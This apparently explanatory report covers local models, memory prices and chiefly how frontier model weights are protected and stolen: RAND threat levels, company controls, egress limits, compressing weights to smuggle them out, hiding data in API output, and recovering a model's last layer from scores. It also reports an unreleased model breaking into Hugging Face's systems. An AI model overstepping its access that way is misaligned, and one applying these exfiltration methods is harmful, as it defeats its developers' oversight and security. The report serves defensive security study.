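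At 4 bits, 20 billion parameters would take up 10 GB, more than the iPhone 16 Pro's memory, but 4 billion would need only 2 GB. Wccftech reports that the model needs only the parameters required for each request. If the device can choose them once, at the start of a request, it could load them from storage then and avoid the constant reading that makes K3 so slow when it runs from a disk.

Apple also has three server models. Wccftech reports that the standard one and an image generator run on Apple's own servers, while the most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Earlier press reports, summarised in *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, described a 1.2-trillion-parameter Gemini model that Google had adapted for Apple's servers. The companies had not confirmed this, and the current models may be different. If the figure is roughly right, Apple's server model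 has about sixty times as many parameters as the one on the phone.

Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models include one with 31 billion parameters, which takes up 17 GB at 4 bits, and one with 26 billion, which takes up 14 GB. Both run easily on the 128 GB laptop. The larger Gemini models run on servers.

Dividing work between personal computers and data centres can save a lot of computing. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80 million questions, sending each either to a small model on a Mac or to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. When the software picked the right model 80% of the time, the combined system used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending every question to the large model.

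Most of the saving came from using smaller models rather than from using people's own machines. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the Mac's chip used about 2.3 times as much energy per question as a data-centre B200 handling one question at a time, and about 28 times as much as a B200 handling 64 at once. These figures cover the chips but not the cooling or other equipment. Even so, a company that wanted only to save energy would do better to run the small model in its data centre too.

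A model that runs on a phone also works without a connection, and the user's data can stay on the device. The company doesn't have to pay for the chip or the electricity, which is a strong incentive if it has hundreds of millions of users.

### The price of memory

Local models need memory most, and in 2026 it became scarce and expensive. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports December forecasts from the market research firm IDC. Supply agreements and firm orders for AI now take up about half of the available capacity for working memory and flash storage. IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682, about 50% more than in 2025.

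Part of this increase comes from companies selling fewer cheap phones. IDC expects them to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, which would raise the average price even if no phone changed price. But it also expects every major brand to raise prices by 10% to 30%. It forecasts that smartphone sales will fall to 953 million in 2027, a quarter fewer than in 2025, and that PC sales will fall by 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027.

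These forecasts have changed a lot, so the direction of the change in sales is clearer than its size. In February, IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) predicted that smartphone sales would grow by 1.9% in 2027, but the December forecast has them falling by 12.6%. The expected fall for 2026 went from 12.9% in February to 16.7% in August (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026), and then down to 14%.

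For local AI, the amount of memory in each device matters more than the number of devices. IDC expected some manufacturers to keep prices steady by cutting memory, so a phone that once had 12 GB might now have 8 GB. The missing 4 GB could have held a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* also predicted that high-end phones in 2026 would stay at 12 GB when they might otherwise have moved to 16 GB.

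Data centres can afford to pay more for memory because many users share it, and Gangwar reports that new manufacturing capacity will probably go to AI and servers first. IDC doesn't expect relief before the second half of 2028.

Local models can keep improving despite the shortage, since the laptop's score rose from 10 to 47 with no extra memory. The shortage is more likely to limit who can use them. Someone who already owns a 32 GB graphics card can download a better model every few months, but people who replace a cheap phone or laptop may end up with less memory for a model than they had before.

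### Smaller models improve while the largest grow

The lag measured by Epoch AI supports the optimistic view that anything the best models can do will soon be possible at home. For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, with a score of 31% on GPQA-Diamond in June 2023. A year later, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters (about one sixty-seventh as many), scored 36% and was also slightly ahead of GPT-4 on LM Arena.

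But the largest models have also grown, and much faster than the memory of personal computers. In early 2025 DeepSeek was serving V3, which would need about 336 GB at 4 bits, or 2.6 times the memory of the best MacBook Pro. Kimi K3 needs 1.4 TB, or 11 times the MacBook's memory. Saad-Falcon and colleagues mention a Dell desktop workstation with 748 GB of memory. It could hold the most heavily compressed version of K3 that Unsloth recommends, but few people would buy one for their own use.

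Small models also improve partly by learning from large ones. Epoch AI names distillation, training one model on the answers of another, as one cause of the short lag. Apple used it to make its on-device models from Gemini. A developer can't distil a larger model until it exists, so as long as this method remains important, home models will tend to lag behind the frontier.

Whether the gap between home and frontier models matters depends on the task. Someone who wants help with letters or summaries may already have a good enough model at home. People doing difficult programming or research keep finding uses for more ability, so six to twelve months is a long time for them to wait. If frontier progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger difference in ability.

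Hardware is therefore a good explanation for why people can't run the newest and largest models at home, but it doesn't explain well why older models remain closed. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which would take up about 88 GB at 4 bits each. The 128 GB MacBook Pro that Apple released in November 2023 could have held the weights and produced 4 or 5 tokens per second, but OpenAI had still not published them in 2024.

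## How weights could be stolen and how companies guard them

A developer that wants to keep the only copies of a model's weights has to prevent theft, which is difficult because the servers that hold the weights also have to answer requests from all over the internet. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, is the usual reference on the problem and describes how thieves might reach the weights and what it would take to stop them. Google and Anthropic use RAND's terms in their security plans.

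### How RAND assessed the threat

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and another four used to work for such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats, meaning attacks by an organisation's own staff.

RAND used these interviews and published records of past attacks to compile a list of 38 methods that could help someone steal weights. It included methods that it found had been used in practice, some that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts said attackers had already used in secret.

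Methods of stealing weights fall into nine categories. Attackers could break into a company's computers through flaws in its software, or steal an employee's login. They could defeat the system that controls access to the weights, or get around it by finding a less protected copy. Some methods are specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software or training an imitation model on the original's answers. Attackers could also intercept data by unusual means, such as tapping a cable or picking up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. Finally, they could enter the building, compromise a supplier, or bribe, threaten or plant an employee.

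A company has to defend against all of these kinds of attack, since even excellent software security won't stop a bribed employee. The weak point can also be something ordinary. A breach at LastPass, which makes a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, and a fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

RAND also divided attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. For each class and method, the experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND discussed the scores with the experts over several rounds and published rough averages. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest. A company that has only prepared for criminals may therefore have no defence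 against these eight methods.

The scores are the experts' judgements. The experts gave similar answers about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers, but their answers varied widely on spies, suppliers, physical break-ins and the strongest states, where public evidence is scarce. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew about had never become public, so RAND warns that its scores may be too low.

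The scores also predate AI models that are good at hacking. In August 2026 OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices after one unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems and another, Astra, appeared to be near or past a critical threshold for cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Small groups with such models may now manage attacks that RAND's experts expected only from larger groups. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so it is unclear how much attackers have gained overall.

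### Five security levels

For each class of attacker, RAND proposed a security level that should usually stop it. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products, multifactor login, a log of who uses sensitive files |
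| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage of weights only on servers, never on laptops; encryption in transit; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
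| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 mostly require ordinary security measures, applied thoroughly. At SL3 a company has to assume that an attacker is already inside, either as an employee or with an employee's login, and design its systems so that that access is not enough to copy the weights. At SL4 it has to build its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software.

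SL5 conflicts with selling access to a model, because a server with no outside connection can't respond to customers' requests. RAND makes an exception for the copies in commercial use, but protecting those to the same standard would require new equipment that can run a model without releasing its weights. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

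The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could never be secure unless a company cut access to a few dozen people at most, and others said this was unnecessary or unworkable. The SL3 measures are good advice, but nobody has shown that a company that adopts all of them would withstand the attackers in the table.

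### Anthropic's controls

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules that it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 security controls it added.

One safeguard is two-person approval. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get permission from a second person. The permission expires automatically. A thief therefore can't get the weights with one employee's stolen login alone, but two employees working together still might.

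Employees' computers also run only approved software. This blocks simpler malicious programs, such as one hidden in an email attachment, but helps less if the attacker exploits a flaw in an approved program. Changes to sensitive code need a digital signature and sometimes extra reviews, which makes it harder to slip in harmful code. Anthropic uses Claude to help check routine changes. At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles.

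Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most of its own employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. ASL-3 covers roughly the same outside attackers as RAND's SL3, but SL3 is also supposed to stop insiders with access.

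Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is plausible for a state that already has weapons experts, but less convincing if the worry is that the state might pass the weights on to others or use them to catch up in AI.

### Why large files help the defender

Most of these controls are common at security-conscious companies, but Anthropic regards its egress limits as more experimental. Egress limits cap how much data can leave a secured computing environment per unit of time. They work well for weights because weights are much larger than most things worth stealing, such as a list of passwords, which could leave in an instant even under a strict limit.

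Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 TB, or 12.48 trillion bits. Over a fast connection of 1 gigabit per second, copying them takes one night:

12.48 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 12,480 seconds, or about 3.5 hours

At 1 megabit per second, it takes most of five months:

12.48 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 12.48 million seconds, or about 144 days

The limit slows theft, which gives the company time to notice unusual traffic and block it, even if the attacker has already got past every other defence. Attackers can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first, so the company needs to set the limit low enough to allow for this.

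A service with customers has to send some data out, but text takes up little space. DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion tokens in one day in 2025. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 672 GB, or an average of 62 megabits per second. A thief who replaced all of that text with pieces of the weights could copy a model of K3's size in 2.3 days, but every customer would notice. If the thief used only 1% of the traffic, copying the model would take more than seven months.

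The limit has to cover the whole service, however. If a company allowed each machine 1 megabit per second, a thief who controlled a hundred machines could steal the weights in about a day and a half. Services that produce images or video need higher limits than those that produce only text, and researchers may need to move large files.

RAND's experts disagreed about this trade-off. Some considered limits on output extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic called its own version preliminary and gave no figures for the limits. Its announcement said the company expected eventually to get them low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult. Setting limits had already helped Anthropic in another way by forcing it to find out where its data was going.

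### Ideas are easier to steal than weights

Egress limits can't protect the knowledge that went into making a model. A 3,000-character description of a new training method is about 24,000 bits, which would take a fortieth of a second to send at 1 megabit per second. An employee could also remember it.

In July 2026, RAND extended its work to the theft of the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 methods of stealing them. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a company can't secure it the way it would secure a file. Someone might reveal an important idea in a brief conversation or by leaving it visible on a screen.

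The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of protection, matched to the same five classes of attacker. The lower levels mostly extend normal business security. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These measures would be a heavy burden for researchers who want to discuss ideas with colleagues.

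Someone who steals a model's weights can run it immediately on suitable hardware, while someone who steals the ideas behind it still has to pay for training but may also be able to build the next model. Guarding the weights therefore protects a company's current product much better than it protects its technical advantage over competitors.

### Who can reach the machines

A network egress limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the data out of the building on a disk. This matters for Anthropic because it runs Claude in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models.

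Anthropic requires companies that host its models to have equivalent protections, including measures against insiders, records of access and review of code changes by several people. In late 2025 a critic argued publicly that these measures couldn't fulfill Anthropic's promise to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams. The critic said such a team at a cloud company, backed by an executive, would have almost unlimited physical access to machines running Claude and could probably extract the weights from one. The critic put the chance of an attempt over the following year at only about 6%, but concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

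Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but the officer could not discuss particular partnerships. Another employee at first said the policy didn't cover this scenario. The employee later explained that the exclusion for sophisticated insiders was meant for people with authorised access to the weights, so the policy did cover cloud staff who could only reach the machines. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against those staff, but did not know all the details.

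Someone with physical access to a server can't necessarily read what is on it. AWS says it designs its servers so that none of its staff, whatever their privileges, can get at customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. This is good evidence that a lone technician couldn't read the data, but weaker evidence that an organised team with time to take a machine apart couldn't, because attackers with physical access have often found ways into hardware that seemed secure. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as the next step, partly because it would reduce the need to trust the machine's operator.

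Outsiders can't settle the argument because the evidence they would need is secret. Anthropic removes details from its public plans partly to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but leaves critics with little to examine. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. Anthropic also hires experts to attack its systems, which is a better test of security, but the company's 2025 description of this work didn't include detailed results.

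### What the companies promise now

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found commitments on weight security in the policies of 11 companies. Of the three leading American developers, Google relates its plans most closely to RAND's scale.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, recommends a security level based on what a model can do. For models that could add to severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Earlier versions recommended plain SL2, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research, and SL4 for models that could replace any of its teams of AI researchers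 at a similar cost.

Google doesn't set a higher security level for biological weapons risks because it thinks the people a model would help most are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. For cyberattacks, it expects defenders to adapt and doesn't think stronger security would justify the harm to innovation. Google has adopted RAND's security goals but not its lists of measures, and it can accept weaker security if this matches what other companies do for similar models.

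Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models can replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. It won't commit to doing this alone, arguing that if careful developers paused development to improve their security while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

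In its safety roadmap, last updated in October 2026, Anthropic says its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. That is months before its July 2027 target for a broad set of security improvements, and it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of them by then. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own.

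Anthropic has also begun experimenting with the kind of isolation that RAND requires for SL5. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments with extreme security and run its usual work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It plans to run inference for some models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes largely left out physical security, so they are better evidence of how much isolation would reduce researchers' productivity than of whether it would stop a state from stealing weights.

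OpenAI is less specific about the attackers it expects to stop. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by more than one person, screening of staff and limits on the rate of access to the weights. OpenAI also runs models in closed-off environments that restrict outgoing traffic by default. These measures resemble Anthropic's, but OpenAI doesn't say which RAND level they are meant to reach.

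A separate OpenAI policy, the Preparedness Framework, links security to what a model can do. In the 2025 version, "High" capabilities triggered security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to "Critical" ones, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Specifying that response became more urgent when Astra approached the critical threshold, and in August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the policy.

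### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer prevents people inside or outside the company from altering or moving unreleased weights without permission. The act doesn't set a minimum level of security.

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. They also agree to protect stored weights, restrict access to them and test the defences.

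OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May to explain how it meets both sets of rules. For Europe, the public document summarizes a fuller framework, so regulators may learn more than customers about how well a company protects its weights. Both sets of rules apply these protections to unreleased weights, so a developer can still publish a model.

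## Experiments on copying weights over a network and through an interface

Companies describe how they protect their weights but publish little evidence of how well the protections work. Researchers have tested how much a thief who has already broken into a server could compress the weights before sending them out. They have also tested how much an ordinary customer could learn about the weights from an API's responses.

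### Shrinking the weights before sending them

Under an egress limit, a thief who makes the weights ten times smaller can copy them in a tenth of the time. Companies already shrink weights through quantization, but they can't go so far that the model runs slowly or answers badly. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can go further. A company uses the compressed weights every time it runs the model, while a thief needs to decompress them only once and can then repair the damage with more training. The repaired weights can take up 16 bits each again, because the thief has already copied them past the egress limit.

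The researchers split each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest match from a list. A thief would then have to send only the list and each match's position in it. With groups of eight weights and a list of 256 entries, a position takes 8 bits, or 1 bit per weight. The researchers compressed the remaining errors in the same way, in up to four rounds, and then retrained the model.

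They tested this on two small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table compares their method with AQLM, an existing form of quantization for running models efficiently. The scores are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Score with the new method | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5% | 56.5% |
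| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

Qwen2-1.5B lost only 1.6 percentage points on MMLU when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, whereas AQLM compression to the same size reduced it to guessing. The surviving knowledge must have come from the compressed weights, because a model with random weights scored only about 26% after the same retraining. MMLU may understate the damage. On ordinary web text, the compressed model's typical probability for the correct next token was about a third lower than the original's.

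The result for Qwen2-7B is much weaker. At 1.52 bits, it scored 22 points below the original model, losing nearly half of its advantage over guessing. The paper emphasises that the new method beat AQLM by 14.5 points at this size, but a thief would care more about the comparison with the original. At 3 bits, the model lost 5 points, and AQLM did just as well. The researchers retrained Qwen2-7B on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller model, so more training might have closed some of the gap.

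Repairing the smaller model took 1 billion tokens, about a seven-thousandth of the 7 trillion in Qwen2's original training data. The same fraction of a $200 million training run would cost less than $30,000, which wouldn't deter anyone able to break into a frontier company's servers. The experiments can't show whether such a short repair would be enough for a frontier model.

### How much smaller the weights can get

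Brown and colleagues say that thieves could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. They suggest a factor of 160 for Llama 3 70B, or 0.1 bits per weight. They didn't fully test a Llama model compressed this far, but they measured the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, which stayed low.

The small difference is weak evidence that the model would still work. It can be small simply because the weights are small numbers, and small errors in many layers can add up. Larger models may well be easier to compress, as the researchers suspect, but the results for the larger of their two Qwen models don't show this.

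The factor of 16 comes from the test on Qwen2-1.5B. It is slightly too high, since 16 ÷ 1.15 is about 14, and it assumes that the company stores each weight in 16 bits. Many models now run with far fewer bits per weight. If a company already uses 4 bits per weight, compressing to 1.15 bits makes the file only about 3.5 times smaller.

Kimi K3's files average slightly more than 4 bits per weight, and copying them at 1 megabit per second would take 144 days. At 1.15 bits per weight, it would take about 37 days. But K3 might not compress as well as Qwen2-1.5B, because Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights, which may leave less redundancy to remove. A thief could get most of this reduction in size without a special compression method, since Unsloth's recommended version of K3 uses only about 1.7 bits per weight.

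### How long a theft would take

Brown and colleagues estimate the time with a simple formula. They imagine a thief who controls many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them:

days needed = M × c ÷ (E × N × s)

- M is the size of the original weights in bits.
- c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original.
- E is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day.
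- N is the number of accounts the thief controls.
- s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data.

The formula only works if c, which the paper calls the "compression ratio", is a fraction such as 1/14. With a number such as 14, which the name could suggest, compression would make the theft slower.

The researchers' example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, a common estimate for GPT-4. They assume the thief controls up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of 100 million daily users, and can hide weights in up to a tenth of the data. The table applies the formula with those upper limits. In the text-only case, each account receives ten pages a day. The second case adds one image, and the third also adds half an hour of speech.

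| What each account receives | 16 bits per weight | 4 bits | 1.15 bits | 0.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 1,500 days | 431 days | 188 days |
| Text and an image | 118 days | 29 days | 8 days | 4 days |
| Text, an image and speech | 6 days | 36 hours | 10 hours | 4 hours |

The paper's main claim is that compression could cut the time from months to days. The second row fits this claim, since the time falls from 118 days to 4, but only if the thief can compress the weights to half a bit each. Qwen2-1.5B had already lost 8 points on MMLU at 0.58 bits. A more cautious estimate compares 4 bits with 1.15 bits, where the time falls from 29 days to 8.

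The type of output matters even more than compression. Adding one image a day makes the theft about 50 times faster, and adding speech makes it another 20 times faster. The researchers suggest running the language model on separate machines from those that produce images and speech, so that the machines holding its weights need to send only text.

They also estimate the thief's chance of finishing undetected, assuming a 0.1% chance of being caught each day. A text-only theft at half a bit per weight would then succeed 83% of the time. If the daily chance were 1%, it would succeed only 15% of the time, so the result depends heavily on a number that nobody knows. The estimate also assumes that the daily chance stays the same however active the thief is, but running 200,000 accounts and compressing a huge model on the company's own machines would give the defenders more to notice.

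The timing starts once a thief has broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights. The experiments therefore show that the file's size protects it less than it seems to, but they don't show how likely a theft is.

### Defences against a compressed theft

Brown and colleagues tested three defences. The first aimed to make the weights harder to compress. Compression exploits similar patterns among weights, so they trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters a little further with a penalty for such patterns. This made the weights 3% to 10% harder to compress. A theft that would have taken 100 days might take 110, a delay that hardly justifies the extra training.

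The second defence, which the researcher Buck Shlegeris had proposed in 2023, was to keep changing the weights. A neural network can produce exactly the same answers with many different sets of weights, so a server could switch between equivalent sets every few minutes. A thief who copied the model slowly would end up with pieces from different sets that didn't fit together. Shlegeris had also described a way around the defence, using mathematical properties of the weights that stay the same through every change and can help to line the pieces up. Brown and colleagues restored one layer this way with little computation, but restoring the whole model at once was much harder. The defence might slow a thief down, but the researchers conclude that it isn't sufficient alone.

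The third was to put a watermark in the weights, a hidden pattern of tiny changes that identifies the copy. The watermark holds 128 bits, enough to record when and where the company loaded the weights. Adding it to one layer takes a tenth of a second, so every server could have its own. If a stolen copy turned up, the company could prove where it came from and would know where to look for the leak.

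The watermark remained fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is a mild test, since the researchers needed about 800 times as many tokens to repair the compressed Qwen2-1.5B. They didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A watermark can't stop a theft, and the owner can read it only after obtaining the stolen weights. It would therefore make it easy to identify a thief who published the weights, but not one who kept them on a private server.

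Another approach is to check the answers for hidden data. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues recalculate answers on a separate trusted machine to find words the model was unlikely to have chosen. They report that this leaves less than 0.5% of the output available for hidden data. Brown and colleagues assumed that up to 10% was available. If the two figures are comparable, checking would make the theft at least 20 times slower, which would more than cancel out the 14-fold compression.

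### Working out weights from answers

An API's answers depend on the model's weights, and if the model is simple enough, an outsider can work out the weights from the answers alone. Suppose a model predicts the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by one weight and its age by another, then adding both results to a third weight. Asking for the prices of three suitable houses gives three equations, which are enough to find all three weights.

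According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that this kind of copying works on linear models, decision trees and small neural networks with a moderate number of requests. Later researchers extended it to somewhat deeper networks by making very small changes to the input and observing how the output changed.

Those methods don't work on language models. A customer can replace one token with another but can't change a token by a millionth. Language models also have more complicated layers, far more weights, and less precise output. Even so, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one complete layer from commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

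### Why scores reveal the last layer

The last layer of a language model turns the model's internal state, a list of numbers, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. For example, if a model has three tokens, an internal state of one number, x, and last-layer weights of 2, −1 and 3, its scores are 2x, −x and 3x. One prompt might give the scores 4, −2 and 6, and another 10, −5 and 15.

An outsider would notice that both sets have the same proportions. This shows that the internal state is a single number and that the weights are in the ratio 2 : −1 : 3. The outsider can't tell how large the weights are, because weights of 4, −2 and 6 would give the same scores if x were half as large.

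The internal state of a real model contains thousands of numbers, and the count of these numbers is called the model's width. LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each prompt produces 32,000 scores, but they can vary in only 8,192 independent ways. After slightly more than 8,192 prompts, each new set of scores is a combination of earlier ones. Counting the independent sets gives the width, and together the sets give the last layer, except for an unknown mixing of its columns that corresponds to the unknown size in the small example.

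Carlini and colleagues first checked this on six models with public weights. For five of them, the width they found was within one of the true value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial APIs didn't return all the scores. Some returned the scores of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, for instance to keep the model from using a certain word. Customers could combine these two features to reconstruct the full set of scores. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models.

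| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The recovered layers of ada and babbage matched the real ones almost exactly, apart from the unknown mixing. The researchers then deleted the data, and they didn't try to recover the last layers of the other three models.

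Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. According to the abstract of a talk in ISI's *Seminars and Events*, they estimated that their method costs under $1,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and that the model's width is about 4,096.

This was the first time anyone had extracted exact information about the weights of a commercial language model, but it covered only a very small part of them. In LLaMA 65B, for example, the last layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model. The last layer is useless without the other 99.6%, which produce the internal state it takes as input.

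The method also can't recover the next layer down in the same way. It works on the last layer because that layer only multiplies and adds, which keeps the pattern in the scores simple. Earlier layers include steps that break this pattern, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way past them. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, although competitors could use the width as a clue to a model's size.

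### How providers limited the scores

The researchers told the affected companies before publishing *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. According to the paper's project page, Google changed its API within the usual 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024. These changes prevented the attack or made it more expensive.

The most direct defence is to stop customers from adjusting scores, but some customers use this feature to control the form of the answers. Hiding the scores while still allowing adjustments isn't enough, because the researchers could still work them out from which token ranked highest, though their best method then needed about 15 times as many requests. They suggested allowing customers to adjust scores or see them, but not both in the same request. A company could also add random noise to the scores, which makes them less useful, or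 disguise the model's width. In one test the researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

APIs that show scores now typically return at most 20 per token, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). This makes it harder to reconstruct the full set of scores, but may hide little of the model's behaviour. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that if an API returns true probabilities, an outsider's uncertainty depends on the total probability of the hidden tokens. If the top 20 tokens have a combined probability of 99%, the outsider is missing only the remaining 1%, even if it is spread across 100,000 tokens.

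In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the number format of a model's scores from 20 scores returned by a single request. They found that GPT-4 used 32 bits and GPT-4o used 16. This might interest a competitor, but it doesn't reveal the value of any weight.

When a company withholds scores, honest customers lose a way to detect unannounced changes to its models. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* recommends that companies provide scores, especially for open-weight models and those well behind the frontier, where theft isn't a concern.

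### Attempts to recover more than one layer

Since 2024, researchers have made progress on the layers that Carlini and colleagues couldn't reach, but under much easier conditions than those of a real API. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an outsider can use a manageable number of requests to recover the weights of a single attention head, which makes one of a layer's comparisons between tokens.

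Real models use many heads in parallel. The researchers proved that in general no number of requests can identify all the weights of such a model, because different weights can produce identical answers. This is little protection against theft, since any weights that give the same answers would be just as useful to a thief.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, recovered weights from two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, for about $1. But they attacked a form of encrypted computing in which the customer receives some of the model's internal values in shuffled order, whereas an ordinary API returns none of these values.

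*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that an outsider with access to a model's scores for possible next tokens can efficiently build a close imitation of the model if those scores follow a sufficiently simple pattern across many prompts. The imitation produces similar text but doesn't contain the original weights. "Efficiently" means that the work grows at a moderate rate as the problem gets larger, so imitating a frontier model could still take a very large amount of work.

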